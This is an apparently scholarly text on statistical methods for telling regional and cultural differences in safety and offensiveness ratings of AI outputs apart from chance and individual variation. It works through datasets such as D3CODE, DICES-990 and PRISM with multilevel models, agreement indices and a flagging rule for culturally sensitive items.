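PRISM is an extreme case, because each person judged only their own conversations. Participants wrote to several models at once about anything they liked, something that reflected their values, or something controversial where they lived, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversations show which topics people bring up. For example, participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. But if Americans give a model lower scores, they may be stricter or may have asked it harder questions.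 Kirk and colleagues partly got around this problem by finding people who happened to ask the same thing. Seven religious and seven irreligious people asked in near-identical prompts whether God exists, and they still differed over which answers they preferred. Fourteen people are too few to compare countries, though.

A crossed design also needs enough raters for each item. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another would reject a response. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 100 raters per country for that one response. If the true figures are 45% and 55%, it needs roughly 400 per country.

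Three raters per region are therefore far too few to judge a single comment, though D3CODE is strong evidence about thousands of comments taken together. Davani and colleagues list a comment complaining about transgender athletes and students. Most raters in four regions found it offensive, and most in the other four did not. Chance could produce this split without any cultural divide. If exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, majorities of three raters would still split four regions against four 27% of the time.

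DICES-990 comes closer to supporting conclusions about individual conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 173 people in the United States and India judge 990 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each rater saw only some of the conversations, but each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. With 30 to 35 raters per country, a study has a good chance of detecting a gap of about 35 percentage points between the countries on one conversation, but will usually miss smaller gaps.

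In DICES-990, raters answered 24 questions about different kinds of harm, and a rater's overall judgment was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of them. Someone who answers "yes" by mistake 2% of the time, independently for each question, would mark 38% of harmless conversations as unsafe. So if raters in one country are only slightly more willing to say "yes" than those in the other, the overall results can differ a great deal.

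DIASAFETY-CC shows the risk of relying on a few raters. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabeled 1,095 short dialogues from an earlier dataset, whose original labels Ajayi and colleagues treat as Western. The share labeled unsafe rose from 46% to 88%. This rise may not be due to culture, because the labeling procedure also changed. The new raters received individual training and had to give a reason for every label, and three-to-three ties counted as unsafe. In two of the five categories, a computer program had produced most of the original labels. In one of these, professional advice, the unsafe share rose from 36% to 81%.

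The three Nigerians also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The three Indians reached 0.42. When raters from the same country differ this much, replacing one of them could change many of the country's verdicts. The written reasons are the most useful part of the dataset because they show what "safe" and "unsafe" labels alone would not. For example, the raters often rejected a response because the chatbot had failed to object to a user's prejudice, even when its own words were mild.

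| Design | Do locales differ on average? | Do they differ on one item? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, thousands of items, 3 or more raters per region (Davani and colleagues) | Yes | No | Broad regional patterns |
| Crossed, 990 items, about 30 raters per country (Aroyo and colleagues) | Yes, for two countries | Only if the gap is very large | Finding strongly contested items |
| Crossed, 66 items, about 100 raters per country (Jiang and colleagues) | Partly: priorities more than overall strictness | Yes, if the gap is large | Ranking a short list of harms |
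| Raters judge their own conversations (Kirk and colleagues) | No, because topics differ | No | Learning what people ask and prefer |
| Crossed, 3 raters per country (Ajayi and colleagues) | No | No | Collecting reasons and hypotheses |

Large numbers of raters are expensive. A study of 800 responses in six countries, with 100 raters per response in each country, would need 480,000 judgments, or 12,000 people rating 40 responses each. With 30 raters per response in each country, it would need 3,600 people. Researchers can save money by starting with 30 and recruiting more for the responses that look contested. They should use new people in the second round and analyze it separately, because some responses will have looked contested in the first round by chance.

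### What D3CODE found

Davani, Díaz and colleagues analyzed the D3CODE ratings by region in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024). Raters in the Arab countries and Latin America found the comments most offensive, with average ratings of 1.19 and 1.13. Raters in East Asia and Oceania found them least offensive, with an average of 0.80 in both regions. Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The three exceptions were North America with Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa with the Indian region, and East Asia with Oceania. The differences remained when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and social status.

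With so many ratings, though, even small differences are statistically significant. The gap between the highest and lowest regions was 0.39 points, less than a third of the typical spread of individual scores. Differences between individual raters accounted for 39.5% of the variation in scores, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. A rater's region is therefore a very weak predictor of how that rater will score a comment.

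Raters might also have differed because they understood the word "offensive" differently. To test this, the researchers gave half of them a definition of extremely offensive language that mentioned profanity, rudeness and an intention to insult. Regional differences remained in this half, though they were somewhat smaller. The definition did not remove all ambiguity, since raters still had to decide what was rude.

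After rating the comments, participants answered 36 questions about their moral values. Two values partly explained the regional differences: care (concern about hurting others) and purity (concern about physical and spiritual contamination). A person who scored one point above their country's average on care, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The figure for purity was 0.05.

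Davani and colleagues' data show clearly that a rater's own values matter, but leave open how much national values do. They conclude that a rater's own values matter more than the country's norms, because the country averages for care and purity had no significant effect. This is too strong, because the estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, almost twice the individual effect. With only 21 countries, that estimate was too imprecise to reach significance.

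### Why the same answer can mean different things

Two people can hold the same opinion and give different answers. When this happens more in one country than in another, a study can report a cultural difference that does not exist.

Translation is the most obvious cause. A word for "acceptable" in one language may be closer to "permitted" in another, so that some raters think about manners and others about the law. Translating a model's response can also change its tone, for instance by using a familiar form of "you" where a stranger would expect the polite one. Tone can be hard to judge even in the original. In a DICES item that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, a user has said everything is fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Some readers may find this considerate and others cold.

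People also use rating scales differently, and survey researchers call these habits response styles. Some readily choose "extremely offensive", while others save it for death threats. Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for amounts of money. They showed each of 1,696 people a random half of a list of 66 kinds of harmful post, and asked how large a fine, in local currency, they would impose for each and how much Facebook should spend to remove it. Participants also rated how upsetting each post would be on an ordinary five-point scale. A scale with a fixed top can hide large differences among the worst behaviors. In the United States, the most severe harm scored only 1.88 times as high as the least severe on the five-point scale, but almost 15 times as high in money.

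The money answers were hard to compare because one participant might fine everyone ten dollars and another a trillion. To make them comparable, the researchers capped the highest values and then rescaled each person's answers to run from zero to the same maximum. The rescaled answers mainly show each country's priorities, because rescaling removed most of the information about whether people in one country are stricter overall. The correlations between the countries' rankings ran from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines), which suggests a good deal of agreement, but the ranks of some harms, including the sexualization of minors, differed by as much as 45 places.

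The countries' rankings of the harms were more similar at the top and bottom of the list than in the middle. This may partly be an effect of ranking. A harm in first place can only move down, while one in the middle can move either way, so random error alone would produce more disagreement in the middle.

Politeness can also distort answers, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. In D3CODE, one group of raters agreed strongly with all six kinds of moral value, and most of them lived in the Indian region, Sub-Saharan Africa or the Arab countries. They may hold all these values strongly, or some may just be inclined to agree. If the people who are inclined to agree also tend to give high offensiveness scores, that habit would create part of the link between moral values and offensiveness ratings.

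Finally, people may be afraid to answer honestly. Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation, and they set no quotas for non-binary people, because collecting this information is unsafe for raters in many countries. Raters in those countries might also hesitate to approve of a response that defends gay couples or criticizes the government, even when the researchers promise anonymity. A "prefer not to answer" option helps a little. If people in one country use it far more often on certain topics, their remaining answers on those topics deserve less trust.

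### Measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group. Researchers usually test this by asking several questions about one attitude. They assume that a person's answer to each question equals a baseline, plus a slope times the strength of the attitude, plus random error.

Suppose a study measures how much people care about respect for the elderly. Raters score three model behaviors from 0 (fine) to 4 (very bad): mocking a user's grandmother, scolding an elderly user, and calling an elderly user by their first name. Invariance has three levels, each stricter than the last.

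- Configural invariance: the three questions reflect a single attitude in both countries. It fails if first names have nothing to do with respect in one of them.
- Metric invariance: the slopes are also equal, so that one more point of concern raises each score by the same amount in both countries. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether concern rises with age.
- Scalar invariance: the baselines are equal too, so that equally concerned people give the same scores. Only then can researchers safely compare averages.

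If average concern is the same in both countries and Country A scores 2.0 on all three questions, Country B should too. But if Country B's translator made the first-name example sound insulting, adding 0.9 to that question's baseline, Country B would score 2.0, 2.0 and 2.9. Its average would be 2.3, and it would appear to care more about the elderly.

Researchers run the test by forcing first the slopes and then the baselines to be equal across countries, and checking each time whether the model fits the data much worse. Questionnaires often pass the metric test, for slopes, but fail the scalar test, for baselines. For example, *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compares Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, and its scales supported comparisons of relationships but not confident comparisons of averages. Whether a scalar failure matters depends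 on the research question. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition* needed only metric invariance because it compared relationships in Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh.

When only a few questions have baselines that differ between countries, researchers can let those baselines vary and hold the rest equal, which gives partial invariance. *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* did this for "I feel like I don't deserve a good life", whose baseline differed between American and Canadian respondents. *Revising the self-report strengths and difficulties questionnaire for cross-country comparisons* describes letting baselines vary one question at a time, starting with the question that fits worst.

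In a study of model behavior, however, a question may fail the test because of the kind of regional difference the study is looking for. For example, people in two countries may care equally about respect but judge the use of first names differently. The test can identify such a question, but it cannot show whether the cause is a local norm or a bad translation. Someone who knows both languages has to read the question and, ideally, ask raters for their reasons.

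### Remedies and their limits

Back-translation catches many errors. One translator puts the item into the new language, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two versions. But a stiff, literal translation can pass this check and still sound rude to a native speaker, so researchers should also ask a few local people to explain each item in their own words before the study begins.

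Anchoring vignettes help account for differences in how raters use a scale. They are short, fixed descriptions that everyone rates along with the real items. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* examines them as a way to compare answers from refugees of different backgrounds. Suppose two raters both give a response 3 out of 4, where higher is worse, but the first gave a mildly rude vignette 2 and the second gave it 3. The first rater considers the response worse than mild rudeness, while the second considers it about the same. The method works only if people use the scale in the same way for vignettes and real items, and if the vignette is equally rude everywhere. The second condition is hard to assume here, because the study is trying to find out whether people everywhere judge a behavior alike. Using several vignettes on different subjects is therefore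 safer than using one.

Giving raters in every country the same control items identifies those who are not paying attention. D3CODE used five comments that the researchers considered completely inoffensive, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and they removed anyone who rated even one of them as offensive. A careless rater who calls everything inoffensive will pass this check, although the researchers separately removed people with uniform answers. More seriously, one of the five comments tells someone not to be so hard on themselves because "Your life will go on". A person who finds this dismissive may be reading carefully, and if such people are more common in some countries, the check removes part of the difference that the study set out to measure. It would be better to mix clearly harmless and clearly harmful items, test them in every country first, and exclude only people who fail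 several. Researchers should also report how many raters they removed in each country.

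## Separating regional disagreement from noise and personal differences

Two people from the same town can disagree about whether a response is acceptable, so a gap between two countries' average scores means little by itself. Researchers have to check whether the gap could be due to chance and how it compares in size with the differences between people in the same country. Suppose ten raters in Country A give a response an average score of 1.9 out of 4, where higher is worse, and ten in Country B give it 2.3. If individual scores typically lie about one point from their country's average, a gap this large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time, even if the two populations held the same opinions. With 1,000 raters in each country, the same gap would almost certainly be real, but it would still be small compared with the differences between people in the same country.

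### Agreement within groups and across groups

One approach starts by measuring how often raters agree, with a correction for chance. The correction is needed because two raters who each mark 10% of responses as harmful at random will agree 82% of the time. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

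*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to groups. It calculates alpha within a group, such as the raters from one region, and a matching figure for pairs of one rater inside the group and one outside it. The Group Association Index is the first figure divided by the second. An index of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher value suggests a shared view that distinguishes the group, and a value below 1 suggests that the group contains people who think differently from one another.

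In this invented example, two raters from Country A and two from Country B judge ten responses.

| Response | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 6 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 7 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 8 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
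| 9 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 10 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Each rater rejects five of the ten responses, so two raters who chose at random would disagree on about half of them (ignoring a small correction for sample size). A1 and A2 disagree on two responses, so agreement within Country A is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. Each rater from Country A disagrees with each rater from Country B on four responses, so agreement across the countries is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2. The index for Country A is 0.6/0.2, or 3.

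Changing two of one person's verdicts would reverse the conclusion. If A2 had accepted response 4 and rejected response 7, agreement within Country A would fall to 0.2, agreement across the countries would rise to 0.4, and the index would drop from 3 to 0.5.

To guard against such accidents, Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the raters' demographic labels many times, recalculate the figures after each shuffle, and count how often chance produces a result as extreme as the real one. With only four raters in two pairs, this test can never rule out chance. There are only three ways to pair them, so a random shuffle recreates the original groups a third of the time.

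On the D3CODE ratings of offensive comments, the index ranged from 1.00 for East Asia to 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa and was significantly above 1 in six of the eight regions. The agreement scores used to calculate these ratios were very low. In Sub-Saharan Africa, agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with outsiders, so a small difference produced a large ratio. Prabhakaran and colleagues also found that other measures gave much higher agreement than alpha, and they suspect that alpha may correct too strongly when one answer is more common than the other.

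A region can have an index of 1 and still judge differently from the rest of the world. East Asian raters gave some of the lowest scores in D3CODE, but they disagreed with one another as much as with everyone else.

Differences within one country can be as large as those between regions. In a second dataset, 104 people in the United States judged 350 chatbot conversations. The index was 0.54 for Asian women and 1.26 for white men, a wider range than across D3CODE's eight regions. But each of these groups had only nine members, and Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's agreement to a strong tendency to call conversations safe.

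Agreement measures are harder to use when researchers want to separate the effect of region from that of age or gender, because they have to divide the raters into smaller groups. Eight regions, three age bands and two genders make 48 groups, but each D3CODE comment has only about 30 ratings. Saakyan and colleagues therefore preferred a multilevel model, which estimates all these effects together.

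### Building the multilevel model

In its simplest form, the model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater effect + item effect + residual

Suppose the average rating is 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A strict rater might have an effect of +0.6 and a harsh comment an effect of +0.8, so the model predicts 2.4. If the rater gives the comment a 3, the residual is +0.6. The residual contains everything the other terms don't account for, including lapses of attention and the rater's particular reaction to that comment.

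The model assumes that rater effects and item effects each follow a bell curve around zero, and it estimates the variance, or spread, of each. For yes-or-no ratings, a related version predicts the odds of an "unsafe" verdict.

In D3CODE, the variance was 0.43 for raters, 0.43 for comments and their topics together, and 1.11 for the residual, which is more than half of the total. Even someone who knew how strict each rater was and how offensive each comment was would often have predicted the rating badly.

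Next, the researchers add demographics:

rating = average + age + gender + ethnicity + rater effect + item effect + residual

Each new term raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed amount for everyone in a group. The rater effect now covers only the part of a person's strictness that these groups do not explain. Finally, the researchers add the cultural zone, one of the groups of countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map:

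rating = average + age + gender + ethnicity + cultural zone + rater effect + item effect + residual

D3CODE did not record ethnicity, so its version of the model omits that term. Compared with people of the same age group and gender in the English-speaking zone, raters scored comments 0.30 points higher in the African-Islamic zone, 0.29 points higher in Latin America and 0.18 points lower in the Confucian zone. The strictest and most lenient zones therefore differed by 0.48 points. This is smaller than the average difference in overall strictness between two people of the same zone, age group and gender, which is about 0.72 points given the remaining rater variance of 0.41.

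### Testing whether the zone adds anything

Extra terms almost always make a model fit its own data a little better, even if they are useless. The likelihood ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than useless terms would produce.

In PRISM, the collection in which people rated their own conversations with chatbots, adding the cultural zone to the simplest model introduced seven terms. The test statistic was 21.3, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the observed ratings. If the seven terms were useless, the statistic would average about 7 and would reach 21.3 only about 0.3% of the time. The zone therefore probably carried some information about the ratings.

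The Akaike information criterion (AIC) balances fit against complexity. It rises by two points for each added term and falls by twice the gain in log-likelihood, and a lower AIC is better. In PRISM, the seven terms added 14 points and the improved fit subtracted 21.3, so the AIC fell by 7.3. The AIC can also compare models when neither contains the other. For example, assigning people to zones by country of birth gave an AIC about three points lower than assigning them by country of residence.

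Neither test shows how large the effect is. To measure that, Saakyan and colleagues compared the rater variance before and after adding the zone. In PRISM, the variance fell by only 1.4%.

### Results from eight datasets

Saakyan and colleagues mainly tested whether adding the zone improved the model when it already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They ran this test on eight datasets and corrected the results for the number of tests. Among them, DIVE and CulturalFrames contain ratings of AI-generated pictures, and CREHate and NLPositionality contain ratings of possible hate speech. "Severity" is the dataset Jiang and colleagues collected on 66 kinds of harmful post.

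| Dataset | Did the zone improve the model? | Change in AIC | Change in rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Yes | −179.9 | −4.8% |
| CulturalFrames | Yes | −41.2 | −18.5% |
| Severity | Yes | −41.0 | −3.2% |
| DICES-990 | Yes | −5.9 | −6.5% |
| CREHate | Yes | −5.1 | −1.1% |
| PRISM | Yes | −4.0 | −1.1% |
| NLPositionality | No | +3.6 | −2.1% |
| DIVE | No | +8.4 | +0.3% |

Adding the zone improved the model in six of the eight datasets and reduced rater variance by an average of 4.6% across all eight. Without CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%, the average is 2.7%. Raters in each country judged a separate set of pictures in CulturalFrames, so its larger reduction may partly reflect differences between the pictures.

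NLPositionality could hardly have shown an effect of zone, because 97% of its raters belonged to a single zone, and Saakyan and colleagues attribute the lack of one to this imbalance. DIVE's raters were born in about 50 countries, but nearly all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Adding zone improved the model when it was the only addition, but not when ethnicity, age and gender were already included. With those terms included, the estimated difference between the African-Islamic and English-speaking zones fell from 0.33 to 0.18 points. Ethnicity and country of birth overlap a great deal in such a sample, so it is hard to separate their effects.

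In CREHate, by contrast, zone alone made no clear difference, but its estimated effect tripled once the model included demographics. Zone and ethnicity probably pulled the ratings in opposite directions, so each partly hid the other's effect. A study that tests regional differences without recording ethnicity could miss such an effect. D3CODE and CulturalFrames did not record ethnicity, so their results show only that zone adds information beyond age and gender.

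To see how small these effects are, suppose ratings have a total variance of 100 units, 20 of which come from differences between raters. A 5% cut in rater variance removes one unit, or 1% of the total. The result in D3CODE is similar. Accounting for the zone removed about 0.02 from a total variance of 1.97. The shares depend on how researchers build the model. In the analysis by Davani and colleagues, countries and regions together accounted for somewhat more of the variance, 3.6%, but still far less than individual raters did.

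Most of that 3.6% came from countries rather than the regions that contain them. Saakyan and colleagues' models have no separate term for country, so one unusual country could produce much of a zone's estimated effect, as China might for the Confucian zone. The models also treat people from the same country as if they shared nothing beyond their zone and demographics, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A new study should also include a country effect.

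The choice of grouping matters too. In D3CODE, the four cultural quadrants fitted the ratings slightly better than the zones did. In PRISM, the zones improved the simplest model, but the quadrants did not.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether age, gender and ethnicity affect ratings differently in different zones. They found clear evidence of this only in D3CODE, the one dataset that balanced age and gender within regions. Women scored comments 0.26 points higher than men in the English-speaking zone but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. Researchers who correct for a shortage of women therefore need to do so separately in each place, because a single worldwide correction would push some countries' scores in the wrong direction.

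### Strictness and disagreement about particular items

A zone effect adds the same amount to every rating from that zone, so it can show that people in one zone are stricter overall, but not that they object to different things. The invented average scores below show the difference.

| | Zone A | Zone B |
|---|---|---|
| **Different strictness** | | |
| Attack on a church | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Advice to stop supporting a parent | 1.0 | 1.5 |
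| **Different priorities** | | |
| Attack on a church | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Advice to stop supporting a parent | 2.0 | 0.5 |

In the first case, Zone B scores both responses half a point higher. This can still change a verdict. If the developer forbids anything that scores 2.0 or more, it will forbid the attack on the church only in Zone B. But one local strictness setting handles every such item, and the gap may come only from how people use the scale.

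In the second case, both zones have an average of 1.5, so the zone effect is zero. A researcher who looked only at that effect would report no cultural difference, although the two zones disagree sharply about both responses. To find a regional periphery of particular behaviors, the model needs another term:

rating = average + age + gender + ethnicity + cultural zone + rater effect + item effect + item-by-zone effect + residual

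The item-by-zone effect is the difference between a zone's rating of an item and the rating predicted from the item's general severity and the zone's general strictness. In the second case, the attack on the church has an average rating of 1.75 across the two zones. Because the zones are equally strict, this average is the predicted rating for both, so the effect in Zone B is 2.5 − 1.75, or +0.75.

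The variance of this effect measures how much the zones disagree about particular items. If it is close to zero, people in every zone rank the items in nearly the same order, and the zones differ only in strictness. The table shows what three values of this variance would mean for two zones, assuming a total variance of 2.0, of which the item effect contributes 0.40.

| Item-by-zone variance | Share of total variance | Correlation between the two zones' item scores | Items on which the zones differ by more than half a point, apart from strictness |
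|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.98 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.89 | 11% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 0.80 | 26% |

A term that explains only 2.5% of the variation can correspond to a disagreement over one item in nine. Researchers should therefore work out how many items regional differences affect, rather than dismiss them because the percentage looks small.

None of the models that Saakyan and colleagues fitted includes an item-by-zone term. Their regressions show that zones differ in overall strictness, and leave any regional disagreement about particular items in the residual. (Their estimate of how many items are culturally sensitive comes from a separate calculation, item by item.)

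In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues list three comments that divided the regions especially sharply. Most raters in the Arab countries and North America found the first two offensive but not the third, while most raters in Sub-Saharan Africa found only the third offensive. This hints that regions disagree about particular comments, because if they differed only in strictness, one of these groups would have objected to everything that the other did. But with so few raters per region, chance could also have produced this pattern.

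Davani and colleagues also compared kinds of comment. For each comment, they measured how much the majority verdict varied between regions. The average standard deviation was 0.47 for comments that mentioned a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people, 0.41 for comments drawn largely at random from disputed material, and 0.31 for comments with moral language. They conclude that comments about social groups cause the most disagreement between regions.

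Chance could also account for the numbers. If opinion on a comment were evenly split in every region, taking the majority vote of three raters per region would still give an average standard deviation between 0.46 and 0.50, depending on the formula. Comments about social groups may divide people everywhere. An item-by-zone term could separate these explanations by comparing regional differences with the disagreement inside each region.

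Estimating this term requires a crossed design, since it can't be recovered from a nested one. With thousands of comments, three raters per region are enough to estimate its variance. It also helps to have some raters judge the same items again a few weeks later, so that researchers can separate settled personal reactions from mistakes, which are otherwise mixed together in the residual.

### What a group difference says about one person

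Some researchers object to sorting raters into groups at all, because a group's average is a poor guide to its individual members. Judging a person from facts about their group is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues argued on this basis against modeling raters by demographic group.

The D3CODE estimates support them on this point. Suppose one person from the strictest zone and one from the most lenient, matched on age group and gender, rate the same comment. If ratings follow a bell curve, the person from the stricter zone will give the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that used a user's country to predict what they find offensive would often be wrong, and it would be stereotyping them.

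Some argue that researchers should group people by moral values instead of region. Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual values and habits predict safety ratings better than demographics do, but note that this information is expensive to collect. The evidence from D3CODE is mixed. Raters' concern about harm to others did predict their scores. But when Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six clusters by moral values, only one cluster had a Group Association Index significantly above 1, compared with six of the eight regions. The clusters' indices ranged from 0.75 to 1.46. The most cohesive cluster had a higher index than any region, but region was the more consistent guide to which raters agreed with each other. These results don't show whether moral values or region would better predict a new person's ratings.

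The objection is weaker for a developer writing a rule for a whole country, who needs to know how opinions are distributed there rather than what any one person thinks. Suppose that a response's average score is 0.30 points below the cutoff for "unacceptable" in the most lenient zone. With the 0.48-point gap from D3CODE, its average in the strictest zone is 0.18 points above the cutoff. Opinions in the two zones overlap heavily, but under the same bell-curve assumption, a majority of people in the strictest zone (about 56%) would find the response unacceptable, compared with about 40% in the most lenient zone.

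In the same figures, 44% of people in the strict zone do not object to the response, so a national ban would overrule them. Researchers should therefore report the share of raters on each side in each country, as well as the averages. Davani and colleagues add that moderation policies should not necessarily differ for a group just because it is more likely to call content offensive.

### Models that predict individual raters

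Other researchers have tried to avoid averaging ratings, either worldwide or by group, by predicting how each rater would judge an item. In 2022, Davani and two colleagues introduced a multi-annotator model, in which a shared network processes the text and a separate output for each rater predicts that person's label. This preserves the disagreement between raters, so a developer can then take a majority vote, report the split or look at particular people.

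Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed the same year, lets a developer specify what kinds of people should sit on a panel. The system predicts how raters of those kinds would judge an item and combines the predictions. A developer could, for instance, compare the results from a panel of people from one country with those from a panel spanning six.

Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 paper added a layer for demographic groups to the multi-annotator design, and this work led them to argue against modeling groups. Saakyan and colleagues report that later research, including a 2025 paper by Orlikowski and others, again found that a rater's own behavior predicts their labels better than demographics do.

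These models can predict missing ratings when each person has rated only some of the items. But a multi-annotator model can predict ratings only for the people in its training data, and a simulated jury can draw only on the raters whom the researchers recruited. For example, a simulated jury of twelve older Ghanaians built from D3CODE would be based on the ratings of about six people.

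## Deciding which items are shared and which are regional

Multilevel models show whether groups of raters differ overall, but a developer also needs to know which items they disagree about. Saakyan and colleagues wrote a second procedure that examines one item at a time. It groups raters into four cultural quadrants instead of the smaller zones, so that each group has more raters per item. The procedure is meant to find culturally sensitive items, which researchers would wrongly label safe if they recruited nobody from the one quadrant that objects.

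### The score for culturally sensitive items

The procedure has six steps.

1. Turn every rating into "safe" or "unsafe". On a scale with several points, any rating above the lowest counts as unsafe. This would have made every item unsafe in the Severity dataset of harmful posts, so there only "very upsetting" and "extremely upsetting" count.
2. For each item, count the raters in each quadrant and their "unsafe" votes. Ignore a quadrant if it has fewer than three raters for the item, or if they all share one gender or age group. In some datasets, the same applies to ethnicity.
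3. Start from a uniform prior, which means treating every possible share of objectors in a quadrant, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Then update it with the votes.
4. Calculate H, the probability that more than half of the people in the quadrant would find the item unsafe.
5. Multiply the quadrant's H by 1 − H for every other quadrant. The result is the probability that this quadrant alone has a majority against the item.
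6. Flag the item if the score is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

If k of n raters vote "unsafe", the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). H then equals the probability of at most k heads in n + 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it can be worked out by hand.

All five raters from the quadrant with traditional and self-expression values voted "unsafe" on the comment about the Roman Catholic Church. H for that quadrant is the probability of at most five heads in six tosses of a fair coin, which is 1 − 1/64, or 0.984. None of the eight raters from the quadrant with secular and self-expression values voted "unsafe", so H is the probability of no heads in nine tosses, 1/512, and 1 − H is 0.998. The score is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98. Saakyan and colleagues list votes from only these two quadrants, so this is the highest the score could be, since any other quadrant with enough raters would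 multiply it by another number below 1.

They applied the rule to the six datasets in which several quadrants had judged the same items.

| Dataset | Quadrants | Usable items | Flagged items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 4 | 887 | 123 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | 2 | 990 | 130 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | 3 | 1,562 | 174 | 11.1% |
| NLPositionality | 4 | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| D3CODE | 4 | 4,453 | 485 | 10.9% |
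| Severity | 3 | 66 | 2 | 3.0% |

The estimate that roughly 10% of items are culturally sensitive comes from these figures and depends heavily on the cutoff. On average across the datasets, the rule flags 10.5% of items at a cutoff of 0.5, 3.4% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9. More than two thirds of the flagged comments in D3CODE score between 0.5 and 0.7, so even if all the rule's assumptions hold, each of these has a 30 to 50% chance of not being culturally sensitive. Only about three comments in D3CODE score above 0.95, so the church comment is a much clearer case than most that the rule flags.

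### Disagreements that the rule misses

Four quadrants can produce 16 patterns of majorities for and against an item. Two are unanimous and 14 are splits, but the rule covers only the four splits in which just one quadrant has a majority against the item. The invented votes below, with 20 raters in each quadrant, show what happens to some of the others.

| "Unsafe" votes in quadrants I, II, III and IV | Pattern | Flagged? |
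|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 18, 2 | One quadrant objects | Yes |
| 2, 2, 18, 18 | Two quadrants object | No |
| 2, 18, 18, 18 | Only one quadrant accepts | No |
| 2, 2, 10, 2 | Quadrant III is split | No |

In the last row, ten raters in Quadrant III might come from a country where everyone objects and ten from a country where nobody does. The rule uses only the quadrant's overall split, which is even, so it gives a score just below 0.5. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that a quadrant can combine very different countries, such as those of the Confucian and Orthodox European zones.

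These omissions also make the datasets hard to compare. With two quadrants, as in DICES-990, exactly one quadrant objects in every split, so the rule covers every split. With three quadrants it covers half of the possible splits, and with four it covers fewer than a third.

The rule also doesn't account for the size of a disagreement. If 45% of people object to an item in one quadrant and 55% in another, the rule will flag it once the panels are large enough. If 55% object in one and 95% in the other, the rule won't flag it, because a majority objects in both.

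To detect any split between quadrants, researchers can calculate the probability that all the majorities fall on the same side and subtract it from 1. This method needs plenty of data because the uniform prior treats each quadrant's majority as an independent coin toss. With four quadrants and no ratings, the probability of a split is already 14/16, or 87.5%. A multilevel model with an item-by-zone term is safer for small panels because it uses all the items to estimate how similar the groups usually are.

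### How many items the rule flags by chance

Suppose two quadrants have three raters each and there is no real difference between them. H depends only on how many of a quadrant's three raters object. It is 0.06 for none, 0.31 for one, 0.69 for two and 0.94 for all three. The rule flags the item if three raters object in one quadrant and none in the other (a score of 0.88), three and one (0.64), or two and none (0.64). Two and one scores 0.47, which is just too low to be flagged.

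If each rater objects with probability 0.5, the chances of zero, one, two and three objections in a quadrant are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The three flagged results have a combined probability of 1/64 + 3/64 + 3/64, or 7/64. Either quadrant could have more objections, so the total doubles to 14/64, or about 22%. If each rater objects with probability 0.2, the same calculation gives 2 × (0.4% + 0.3% + 4.9%), or about 11%.

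The second figure is close to the rates in most of the datasets, but the real panels were mostly larger, so the match doesn't show that chance produced those rates. Items had an average of 26 raters in CREHate, 30 in D3CODE, 32 in DIVE and 52 in DICES-990, divided among two to four quadrants. The next table repeats the calculation for larger panels, still assuming two quadrants and no real difference.

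| Raters in each quadrant | 20% object | 30% object | 40% object | 50% object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 17% | 21% | 22% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% | 21% | 28% |
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 31% |

Larger panels almost eliminate false flags on items that few people object to. They do not help with items that divide people evenly everywhere, because no quadrant has a true majority and the apparent majority in each one depends on chance in sampling. Adding quadrants reduces these false flags because more conditions must hold at once. With large panels, the rule flags an evenly divided item about 10% of the time with three quadrants and 2% with four.

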